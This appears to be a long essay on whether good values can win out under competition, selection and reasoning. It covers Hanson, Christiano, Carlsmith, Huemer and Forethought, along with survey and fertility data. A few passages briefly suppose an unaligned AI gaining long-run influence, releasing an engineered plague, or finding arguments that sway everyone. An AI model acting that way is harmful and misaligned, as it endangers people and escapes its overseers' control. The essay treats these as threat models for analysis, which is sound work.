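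Even in Hanson's model, the colonization front is only a thin shell. He predicted that few colonists would stay far behind it, and that large regions there would have vast unused resources. Patient agents could settle in those regions once they had no chance of catching up with the front, if they still wanted what their ancestors wanted.

### The cost of faithful successors

An agent can use what it wins in a competition to promote its original values only if it still holds them at the end. An agent competing over cosmic distances would have to redesign itself and its successors many times, each time making sure that the new version still wanted the same things. Agents that are happy for any successor to have power can skip this check. They can adopt untested designs, copy themselves freely, and have new experiences without worrying about being changed by them.

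An agent can put off art and leisure until the competition is over, but it has to check its successors while it is still competing. If the checks use a twentieth of its income, the left-hand column of the table applies to it again.

Error correction does not remove the problem, because it keeps copies identical, while competition may reward new designs. Less familiar designs may offer more, but they are also harder to verify. History provides some support for this. Countries whose colonies eventually broke away have had great influence through them, and the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that work hardest to control what their members believe. But these powerful societies differ from stricter ones in many other ways, so the evidence is weak.

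Carelessness also makes a value lose successors. Suppose that careful agents grow by 1.9% a year and lose no successors to other values, while careless ones grow by 2.0% but 0.2% of their successors change values each year. Each careless value then grows by about 1.8% a year, not counting converts it gains, and falls behind the careful one. Careless agents as a group still grow by 2.0%, because a successor with changed values is usually just as careless. After 10,000 years, the careful agents would own almost none of the total, even if no single value had outgrown theirs. Selection might favour some intermediate amount of care, depending on how often designs change and how easy they are to check.

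The same pressure would act on any agent with a fixed goal, including a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If preserving values takes a lot of resources, human values are less likely to prevail, but any one arbitrary goal is also less likely to prevail permanently. Christiano's reply therefore works best if the growth phase is short or if checking soon takes almost no resources, but neither is known to be true.

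### Contests that agreement could stop

Competition can also make everyone worse off without favouring anyone's values. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known account of these "multipolar traps". In such a trap, competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Once some do, the rest must follow, and in the end all have lost what they sacrificed and nobody is ahead. Alexander named several things that limit these traps, including spare resources, physical constraints and coordination, and argued that technology would weaken all of these limits.

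The title refers to Moloch, a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. If everybody hates the system, somebody must be keeping it going, and in the poem that is Moloch. In a passage quoted in the Language Log blog post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Alexander explained that picturing the system as an agent helps people notice how unlike an agent it is.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That may be true of many traps, where a few people willing to sacrifice first can start an agreement.

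In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith criticized Alexander's essay for treating two problems as one. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so they share an interest in a treaty, even if it is hard to write one that both can trust. But good values might also be at a disadvantage against a rival that has no wish to stop. Carlsmith compared cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard. Coordination can't solve this problem, because the rival is already getting what it wants.

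He gave the burning of the cosmic commons as an example of the first problem, since everyone racing for the galaxies might prefer to go slower and waste less, if they want the galaxies for something. In Hanson's model, selection eventually fills the front with the fastest colonists, some of whom may care only about speed. A race that everyone would at first prefer to slow down can therefore come to include rivals who don't want to slow down, so a treaty would be worth most at the start. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) likewise holds that the mix of personalities among our spacefaring descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

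### Where good values may be at a real disadvantage

Carlsmith sets aside two worries that he regards as less fundamental. The first is that biological humans will become uncompetitive as workers. He is sure this will eventually happen, but people's values can still direct work that others do for them. Someone can hire a guard to watch over their children, for example, and machines might serve people in the same way. The second worry is that AI won't pursue the goals its engineers choose, and he assumes that engineers have solved this problem. Even then, good values could lose because of what they contain.

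Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants to grow and consume resources for their own sake. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, while someone who wanted to use the galaxy for happy people, or even for paperclips, would not.

This advantage may be limited. If burning one galaxy captures more than one, patient agents will burn it too, so locusts can outdo them only through attacks that burn more than they capture. Suppose, as an invented example, that each side has 50 galaxies and locusts must burn four to capture one. If they burned all 50, they would capture only 12.5, and their rivals would keep 37.5. If locusts could capture a galaxy by burning fewer, both sides would have to arm, and locusts would never agree to disarm because they like building weapons.

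It isn't obvious that such agents would exist. In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that his method was a little unfair, because he could pick whichever rival would do the most damage. But he also thinks selection could gradually produce locusts from agents that began with other goals, because an agent that comes to value power or wealth for its own sake may compete slightly better.

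An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a strategy that requires it. The most competitive way to run a society might also involve suffering or tyranny, which would defeat the purpose of winning. Carlsmith points out that the success of free societies, which people sometimes cite in reply, comes from a hundred years of history that covers very few of the possible political systems. Christiano thought that strong scruples about how to gain resources probably do break his assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He gave the related example of agents who hold 1% of the resources and threaten to destroy the world unless they get half, a strategy that those who hold the other 99% can't copy.

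Good values may include keeping biological humans alive, which gives enemies something to threaten. Christiano imagined an AI that released an engineered plague or wrecked the ecosystems people rely on. Machines also have fragile infrastructure, so it isn't certain which side would be more exposed. Humans might also have to stay alive so they can work out what they want and tell their machines. If a machine is supposed to do whatever its owner wants, an enemy can attack it by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would accept such a life.

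The same dependence affects how much people can save. In another of Christiano's examples, an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of them to the long run, while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI would get about 9% of the long-run influence. Christiano called this a one-time advantage, which a majority could reverse, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai, who debated the essay with him at length, found this "too glib", because even a one-time advantage for the AI could mean losing much of what the universe might have offered. The larger danger may be that the advantage recurs. If humans had to spend a fixed share of their income every year on staying alive, their resources would grow more slowly for as long as growth continued.

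**Indifference to value drift.** Some agents may not care what their successors value, and so save the effort of checking them. Carlsmith includes this in his list, and it may be a more likely danger than pure locusts, because an agent can be careless about its successors without having a strange goal.

Some values may be easier to talk people into than others. Christiano gives the example of a world where it is easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. People with the simple value can spread it by persuasion, and people with the subtler one can't do the same. In the Price equation, this disadvantage falls under transmission, so competing harder for resources would not remove it. Christiano had mixed feelings about it, because he endorses some of the arguments that change people's minds but would not be reassured if a machine had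 searched through all possible arguments and found one that worked on everybody.

**Lack of reflection.** Agents who never ask whether their strategy causes suffering can pursue it without hesitation, even if thinking about it would appall them. Reflection also takes time, and a commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that a race to launch space probes would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. In Shulman's set-up, where two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, one that paused for little more than ten years could find its neighbour's fastest probes already arriving. This delay would handicap it much more than the extra instructions its own probes would have carried. A 10,000-year reflection would be safe only if nobody nearby could launch first.

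### How bad a future of locusts would be

Carlsmith takes seriously the usual prediction that unlimited competition would eliminate consciousness and joy, leaving nothing of value or a great deal of suffering. But he thinks people may underrate such a world, and he came to regret the word "locust", which makes its inhabitants sound like pests. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, in which case competition would not remove it. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Competition might reward some cooperation, but people often aren't nice to the weak, who have little to offer in return. Such a world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as they do in an ecosystem.

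He still would not let competition run, because he thinks it plausible enough that such a future would be really bad. He thinks that coordination could prevent many of the contests that nobody wants, that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would need "a good deal" of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. But he finds the necessary controls frightening, since stopping certain kinds of agent from arising or growing powerful carries the same risks of tyranny and stagnation as a singleton.

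A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the talk thought that Carlsmith overestimated the damage. The commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, because objects there are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrives first can defend them easily. The commenter concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, which follows if locusts take nothing when defence is easy and everything when it isn't. However, the most efficient structures may be easy targets.

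The figure is a guess about a kind of warfare nobody has seen, and the zero in it is optimistic, because locusts could still reach some unclaimed galaxies first, where easy defence would protect them as well as anyone else. The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it spread through. According to another comment in the discussion, agents with few resources might be able to trigger it, so safety would require policing everywhere. Strong defences in space would also do little about disadvantages that can take effect before anyone leaves Earth, such as having values that are hard to explain or being unwilling to lie.

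## The view that reasoning changes values

Christiano worried that a machine might find arguments that could persuade anyone to abandon good values. Other writers think people came to hold good values largely through argument. If they are right, a long reflection would continue a centuries-old process, and Hanson's account of the past leaves out one of the main causes of value change.

### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

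The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the history of values looks nothing like the random walk Hanson thought it resembled. Societies have moved towards liberal values on slavery, war, torture, democracy and votes for women. They have moved in the same direction for centuries, and nearly every country has taken part. Huemer defines liberal values as treating people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. In 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable today.

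Huemer concludes that liberal values are spreading because they are correct, and that people can recognise this with the same general ability that lets them do mathematics. His argument includes a causal claim, that reasoning has pushed values in one direction, which is separate from the question of whether moral truths exist. He supports the causal claim mainly by ruling out other explanations.

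Another explanation for the spread of liberal values is that liberals had more surviving children. Huemer answers that values have changed too fast for that. Open racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists then began having smaller families. Suppose 1% of a population holds a value and has 50% more children than everyone else, all of whom keep the value. The holders would become a majority after 12 generations, or about 300 years. If each holder instead persuaded one other person every decade, they would be a majority within 60 years. But fashion, envy and force can also spread a value that quickly, so the speed of the change is evidence against the birth-rate explanation but not evidence that reasoning caused it.

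Another alternative is that each change had its own local cause. Huemer replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many unrelated causes had all pushed in a liberal direction. This reply is weaker against a single cause that affects many values at once, such as growing wealth. Huemer considers whether people have genes that make them more liberal when they are rich and secure, but sees no reason why evolution would have produced such genes. He also points out that aristocrats were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else.

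His own explanation is that values change in small steps. Few people can reject their society's norms wholesale, but some are a little less biased than their neighbours and argue for a modest reform. Once society accepts it, the next reformers start from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, whose promises he thought worthless. After people took his kind of toleration for granted, they could more easily extend it to atheists.

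Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents, and so come across better in debate, and because thoughtful people often have influential jobs. A talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality, for example, will sway more people than a steelworker who opposes it. But this kind of influence is biased transmission, and it would spread mistakes just as well. To illustrate older attitudes, Huemer quotes praise of war from Friedrich Nietzsche, Émile Zola and the historian Henry Adams, and a defence of capturing slaves from Aristotle. Reflective and influential people have often been on the illiberal side, so his case depends mostly on the claim that better arguments tend to win, for which he gives little direct evidence.

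He also leaves out selection between groups, though he accepts elsewhere that groups that taught loyalty to their own members expanded at the expense of groups that didn't. A selectionist could similarly argue that liberal societies expanded at the expense of others in an industrial age, without claiming that individual liberals had more children.

### Safety and inclusive morality

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, propose the kind of single cause that Huemer doubted. They want to explain "inclusive" moralities, which extend concern beyond one's own group. In their view, exclusive morality is a flexible response that people develop when they grow up with signs of threat from outsiders. They compare it to the armour that water fleas grow when they detect chemical traces of predators.

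This account can plausibly answer both of Huemer's objections. Dangerous neighbours must have come and gone many times during human evolution, so selection could have favoured a flexible response. A rich aristocrat could still feel threatened by rivals or by the people he ruled.

In their later book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. It can erode if those conditions return. A false belief that outsiders are a threat can have the same effect, because people learn about outsiders largely from what others tell them.

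Buchanan and Powell use this account against "evoconservatives", who think that evolved human nature puts firm limits on how far moral concern can spread. They argue that the standard evolutionary explanation of morality can't account for the most inclusive parts of present-day morality. If they are right, selection produced the flexible response and safety allows people to be inclusive, but something else has to determine whose interests they include. Safety may make someone willing to consider a stranger's interests, but it doesn't determine whether they think a chicken's interests count. Reasoning could determine that, but so could sympathy or fashion.

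Hanson also thinks wealth eased the pressure on people's values, but he expects our distant descendants to be poor again. On Buchanan and Powell's account, that poverty would probably bring back exclusive morality, however good the arguments against it were. Their optimism therefore depends on the world staying fairly rich and safe.

### What people of the past would endorse

In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Mowshowitz argued more modestly that most people of the past would endorse most of our values if they reflected on them. He imagined bringing an average ancient Greek or Egyptian to the present. He expected that, after the initial shock, the visitor would approve of our long lives, good health and comfortable houses. He expected a more mixed reaction to our values, but thought the visitor would come to accept, for example, that slavery was wrong.

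Hanson answered with a list of changes that the visitor would reject. It included abandoned gods, neglected family lines, insolence towards authority, less respect for elders, more self-indulgence, more promiscuity, and caring more about romance than about devotion to family. Many visitors would also dislike how we command and destroy nature. Mowshowitz replied that most of the old attitudes had been necessary for prosperity and social order. Hanson then asked whether he wanted to keep the adaptive features or just the ones he liked.

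Hanson's list has almost nothing in common with Huemer's. Huemer found it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes had moved away from liberal values, but many of Hanson's examples are about duties to gods, parents and ancestors. A visitor could accept everything Huemer says about slavery and torture and still think we had lost something important. How much endorsement we should expect therefore depends on which changes we ask about.

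The visitor's approval also wouldn't show that reasoning had caused the changes. Hanson discussed a similar case with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who mentioned a novel in which Plato arrives in the modern world and immediately adopts its values. Aaronson found that implausible, but thought our world might come to seem ordinary to Plato after a decade. But ten years among us would affect Plato in many ways besides giving him new arguments, and Hanson claims that people mostly go along with the world they live in. A better test would be to give Plato the arguments and leave him in Athens. Hanson added that history might have taken another course if our ancestors had started out differently, even if any human who joined our world now would come to agree with us.

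### The abolition of slavery

Every country in the world has now outlawed slavery, most of them within the past two centuries. Huemer grants that particular events explain abolition in particular countries. Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed most American slaves to help win the Civil War. His proclamation raised morale in the Union army and encouraged slaves in the South to escape. But Huemer thinks it would be too great a coincidence if unrelated events had led to the same result in every country.

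The countries did not act independently, however. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that many of them abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Their decisions are therefore closer to a single case than to a hundred separate ones. Britain's industrial wealth helps to explain why it could make other countries abolish slavery, but not why it turned against slavery and chose to use its power in this way.

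Some explain abolition by economics. In the version Huemer discusses, slavery suited farming societies and became less useful as industry spread. He calls this account speculative and objects that it doesn't explain why democracy and women's suffrage spread in the same period. The simplest version, that slavery ended because it stopped being profitable, also fits the American case poorly, since Southern slaveholders fought a war to keep their slaves.

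A subtler version of the economic explanation is that Northerners could more easily listen to the case against slavery because they depended on it less. The economy would then affect who was open to the argument, and the argument would affect what they concluded. Self-interest alone would more likely have left most Northerners indifferent to slavery, although some free workers may have feared competing with slaves. This mixed explanation has the same structure as Buchanan and Powell's theory, and it seems more plausible to me than either argument or economics alone.

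Outside pressure can also produce sincere belief. Forethought gives the example of the Mormons, whose church had made polygamy a defining practice. Under intense pressure from the federal government, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a divine revelation to end it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A country that abolished slavery to satisfy Britain could also have come to condemn it sincerely, without anyone there having been persuaded by argument. Oppressed groups also changed the world's values through protests and strikes, which worked partly by persuading people and partly by causing trouble for those who ignored them.

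A selectionist can point out that the societies that opposed slavery were rich and powerful, and that we are their heirs. We would probably praise whichever values had won. Forethought illustrates this with a passage by the writer Douglas Hofstadter about people watching a sunset from a beach. Each person sees a line of reflected light on the water pointing straight at them, and may feel lucky to be standing in the right place.

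This is a good reason not to treat our approval of abolition as evidence of what caused it. But it doesn't show that opposing slavery helped anyone become powerful. Britain was already rich and powerful while it still traded in slaves. Its later opposition to slavery may have spread with its power, much as the English language did, without adding to that power. The selection term in the Price equation would still be positive for such a value, because it measures only whether a trait is correlated with success.

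If that is what happened, a great deal depended on what the first industrial power came to believe. Forethought similarly suggests that modern values in general might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Power would then explain why certain values spread so widely, but argument could still be one reason people first adopted them.

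Hanson can't easily argue that selection caused abolition, because he lists abolition among the trends that might be maladaptive. He could say that abolition accompanied wealth in the short run and will accompany low birth rates in the long run, but he would then need evidence that it contributed to either.

### How likely values are to converge

Forethought's main question is whether most people with power would eventually understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. The essay concludes that this is unlikely, even if no catastrophe or early lock-in prevents it.

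The essay offers three explanations of why values have recently become more alike, and none gives much reason to expect the trend to continue. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that depended on who won particular contests. They may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage once AI makes human labour worthless. Or global trade may have rewarded countries for conforming. The essay also considers whether people became wiser and better educated, but doubts that this would be enough. Many past reforms succeeded because the victims spoke up, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never would.

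Present agreement is also a poor guide to whether people will agree later. People with very different values agree about health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. They may disagree much more once they have plenty of both and must decide what to use them for. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

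The essay also describes this as a random walk, in which two independent walkers would on average be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from where they started. This model assumes that good arguments don't move everyone's values in the same direction, but Huemer thinks they do.

Forethought's broader argument doesn't depend on that assumption. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer could produce them.

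Superintelligent advisers could help people reason far better, but people might choose ones that share their outlook, as politicians mostly do with their advisers today. Greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forethought also warns that competition could determine the future even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, which is Assadi's evolutionary future.

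The authors are more hopeful about bargaining. Even if only a small minority reached the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, they could trade with people who want other things. If most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a minority wanted to fill the universe with happy beings, the majority could keep our galaxy and the minority could take the rest. Such deals would work less well between groups that both wanted as many galaxies as possible. A group that threatened to create things others found terrible could also destroy much of the benefit.

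MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. These arguments first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. This is an estimate of expected value, not the probability that people will agree. If trade works as the authors hope, reasoning could do a lot of good while persuading very few people, but those few would need to keep enough resources to bargain with.

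## Evidence on what has changed values so far

Huemer and Hanson both argue mainly from historical examples, and each can choose the ones that support his case. Surveys, birth records and the fates of small societies test parts of their dispute more rigorously. But most of this evidence covers less than a century, and a single result is often consistent with more than one cause.

### How fast group selection can work

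Hanson thinks selection among small societies kept cultures adaptive in the past. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested claims of this kind in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection* (1995), using the extinction of groups in New Guinea. The extinction rate limits how quickly a custom can spread by helping groups survive.

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the groups without a helpful custom die out in each generation, that groups with the custom never do, and that the survivors split to fill the empty places. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation. With invented extinction rates and generations of 25 years, the custom takes this long to spread from 10% of groups to 90%:

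| Groups without the custom that die out per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 218 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 42 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 500 |

Real customs would usually take longer, because few protect a group completely. A custom that only halved a 10% extinction rate would take about 2,000 years.

Cultural group selection also requires customs to stay with the groups that hold them. Boyd and Richerson (2010) point out in *Transmission coupling mechanisms* that it depends on the same kinds of mechanisms that produce tree-like patterns of cultural variation. If neighbours borrow freely, a custom can outlive the group that started it, and it then spreads by biased transmission rather than group selection.

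Group extinction could therefore have shaped values as farming spread over thousands of years, but it is far too slow to explain many recent changes. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, according to *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020), so few did that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question.

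### Material conditions and values

The historian Ian Morris links values to sources of energy in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Hanson's account of forager and farmer values is similar. But a match between how people live and what they value could come from selection among societies, from copying prosperous neighbours, or from a direct response to circumstances, like the response to threat that Buchanan and Powell describe. We can't tell which from the match alone, and there are few independent cases to compare because industry spread across the world from one starting point.

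The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981. Researchers compared the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 of its questions, and Hanson discussed the results in *World Value Drift*. For each question, the researchers measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

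People in Australia and Pakistan gave similar answers about obedience when the survey first covered their countries, with 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis calling it important. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%.

Countries joined the survey at different times, so a changing mix of countries could have produced the same pattern. To check this, the researchers compared the same 33 countries across three decades. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and 2010s. The divergence therefore seems real, but it has slowed.

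On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive, while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. This is evidence against a single world culture, at least among ordinary people. It also challenges Huemer's view that nearly every country has taken part in the liberal trend. Huemer could reply that none of the seven questions is about slavery, torture or war, which are among his main examples.

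Hanson called the results "mildly good news" but thought there was still far too little variety. He added that the world's elites are probably much closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The World Values Survey samples whole populations, so it can't show whether he is right about elites. A survey of legislators, judges and journalists in many countries would be a better test.

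Neighbouring countries became more alike in these data. The standardised association between being close together and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave of the survey to 0.35 in the seventh. Random changes, independent in each country, would also make countries drift apart, but they wouldn't make neighbours more alike. Countries in the same region must have influenced one another or responded to something they shared. Neither explanation requires that some values helped their holders multiply, and Hanson himself noted that the divergence didn't seem to have much to do with fertility.

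The survey also tests the idea that material conditions determine values. Wealth was the strongest correlate of having similar values, which supports that idea. But income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, while the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality widened by half. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Wealth may push values in a common direction, but other things seem to determine how far they move. The survey's forty questions and forty years are also a narrow basis for a general law, especially since the period includes the end of the Cold War.

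### Whether adults change their minds

An average can change because adults change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Kiley and Vaisey tried to tell these two causes apart by examining 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in General Social Survey data from 2006 to 2014. The survey had interviewed the same adults three times, two years apart.

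Kiley and Vaisey looked at whether a person's second answer predicted the third better than the first answer did. Someone who had changed their mind should repeat the new answer. If the change came from a passing mood or a mistake, the person would be as likely to return to the first answer as to repeat the second. Their measure, φ, is 0.5 when the first two answers predict the third equally well and approaches 1 when changes last.

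Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the questions, about 40%. For most of the rest, φ was only slightly above 0.5. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had lasted, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer by chance, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

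That is probably an undercount, because some of the 129 may also have changed their minds for good. If everyone else was equally likely to give either answer, there must have been about 37 lasting changes (37 plus half of the remaining 220 is 147), or 1.6% of the sample in two years. At that rate, 100 adults would make about 40 lasting changes on this question alone over 50 years.

Whether generational replacement matters more than individuals changing their views is also less clear than it looks. If adult life lasts 60 years, about 3.3% of adults are replaced every two years. If support for a policy is 30 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace, average support rises by one point. Lasting changes by 1.6% of adults could have a larger effect if they all went the same way, though in practice many would cancel out. The method also can't detect a shift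 that moves everyone's answers equally in one direction, as a very persuasive argument might.

The general stability had clear exceptions. Adults' answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. So did their party affiliation and churchgoing, perhaps because people who join a group make friends who help keep them there. Support for legal marijuana also rose in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger cohorts rather than to adults changing their minds.

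Younger adults changed more on some questions. For example, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted. Older adults changed more on a few others, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think much about until it affects them.

In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years. He found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions and none on 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade.

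Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that these findings are compatible, and that the useful question is how much people change. They examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. For the median question, changes during the survey accounted for about 9% of the systematic variation in people's answers, and the highest figure was 26%. The rest came from stable differences between people. But these differences include the effects of any changes before the survey began, so someone who lost their faith at 40 and joined a survey at 45 would count as stable. The 9% therefore understates how much of the variation comes from changes in adulthood.

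For more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among other people. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views rather than leave them open to new information. This result may count against Huemer's view that thoughtful people lead moral change, although the graduates might have been persuaded earlier, as students.

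If young people learn values that differ from their parents', the change that comes as generations replace each other belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. It works through deaths, as natural selection can, but people with every kind of view die. The surveys suggest that people learn many of their values early in life, which supports Hanson's remark that new humans cause most value drift. They don't show whether those people learned from arguments, friends or television.

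### Whether large families will reverse falling fertility

Fertility is the most direct place to look for natural selection, since people who have more children leave more successors by definition. Children from large families also tend to have larger families themselves. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this tendency into a population forecast. The United Nations assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen to a low level, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation for the change in an inherited trait per generation:

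Δ*f* = *h*²(*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genes, and *θ* is the average size of the families that children grow up in. *θ* is larger than *f* because big families contribute more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has five, the average is three children per woman, but the average child belongs to a family with 4.3 children.

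Collins and Page set *h*² at 0.3, the middle of a range of estimates drawn largely from studies of twins and families. They assumed a distribution of family sizes for which *θ* is always one more than *f*, so selection adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation. Their median forecast for the world's population in 2100 is 12.4 billion, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's method. They forecast that North American fertility will reach 2.67 children per woman, compared with 1.85 under the UN's method.

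This is natural selection of genes rather than cultural traits. The genes could work through a desire for children, personality, or the physical ability to conceive, and Collins and Page take no position on which. Large families could therefore become more common without the change Hanson predicts, in which people come to value descendants in the abstract. Collins and Page also say cultural change could speed up or slow the rise they forecast.

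In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue that cultural change could prevent the rise in fertility altogether. They point out that in Collins and Page's model, fertility rises continually in countries that have completed the transition to small families, but this did not happen in rich countries over the previous half century. They also found that fertility was falling even in groups that had many children. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, younger cohorts of women had fewer children by the age of 30 than older cohorts had. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about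 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

Their second argument is about children who don't follow their parents. Let *F* be the number of daughters that an average woman in a high-fertility group has, and *p* the share of those daughters who keep the group's way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1

The condition becomes stricter if outsiders can join, but a population can still shrink. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. The high-fertility group keeps 80% of its daughters and gains 25% of the other group's. Under these rates, selection favours the high-fertility way of life, whose followers eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

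### The Amish extrapolation

Hanson expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to replace the dominant culture if nobody fixes that culture. If there are 400,000 Amish and their number doubles every 20 years, they would reach 8 billion after a little over 14 doublings, or about 290 years. Hanson has called such projections naive, but still thinks this one is more likely than any other specific scenario.

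The calculation assumes that neither family size nor the share of children who stay will change for nearly three centuries. The table varies both, using illustrative figures, and assumes 25-year generations and no converts. The first row reproduces the 20-year doubling time.

| Surviving children per couple | Children who stay | Growth per generation | Time to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 90% | 2.4-fold | 285 years |
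| 5.3 | 60% | 1.6-fold | 530 years |
| 3.0 | 90% | 1.35-fold | 825 years |
| 3.0 | 70% | 1.05-fold | 5,100 years |
| 3.0 | 60% | 0.9-fold | never |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.99-fold | never |

Departures alone are unlikely to stop a group with such large families from growing, since more than 60% of the children would have to leave. Falling fertility is a greater threat to the group's growth, because it slows that growth and means fewer departures would end it.

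Even a gradual fall in fertility could end this growth. If the group in the first row kept 90% of its children but had families 10% smaller in each generation, it would peak at about 22 million people after 225 years and then shrink. Fertility among religious American women fell faster than that, by 20% in about 30 years. The Amish are far more insular than most religious Americans and may resist the trend for much longer. But Hanson's forecast depends on them resisting it for ten generations or more, while they grow from a small minority into a population with its own cities, industries and governments.

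If they did succeed, it would be a clear case of natural selection of cultural traits, because nobody outside the group would have to find their values attractive.

### Telling selection from chance

Some changes may have no systematic cause. Biologists often begin with a neutral model, in which no variant has an advantage, and ask whether selection explains the data better. Archaeologists and anthropologists have used neutral models of culture, but Sabzian notes that there has been little debate about how much cultural change is due to selection and how much to chance.

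Sabzian's own data are about crops rather than values. He used five farm censuses between 2002 and 2022 to see how many of 52 crops each American county grew, and how often counties moved from one number to another. He then projected those rates of change for 60 years from 1997. Most of the crop counts that became more common did so quickly at first and then levelled off. Sabzian takes this as a sign that farmers were choosing whatever paid best where they lived, which is a form of biased transmission if they learned it from one another.

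This inference is weak because the curves are projected rather than observed. Systems that change at fixed rates tend to move quickly at first, then slow as they approach equilibrium, whatever makes the farmers switch. Sabzian also acknowledges that the final distribution, with a few common crop numbers and many rare ones, resembles what random copying can produce. Farmers can also respond to soil and prices without copying anyone.

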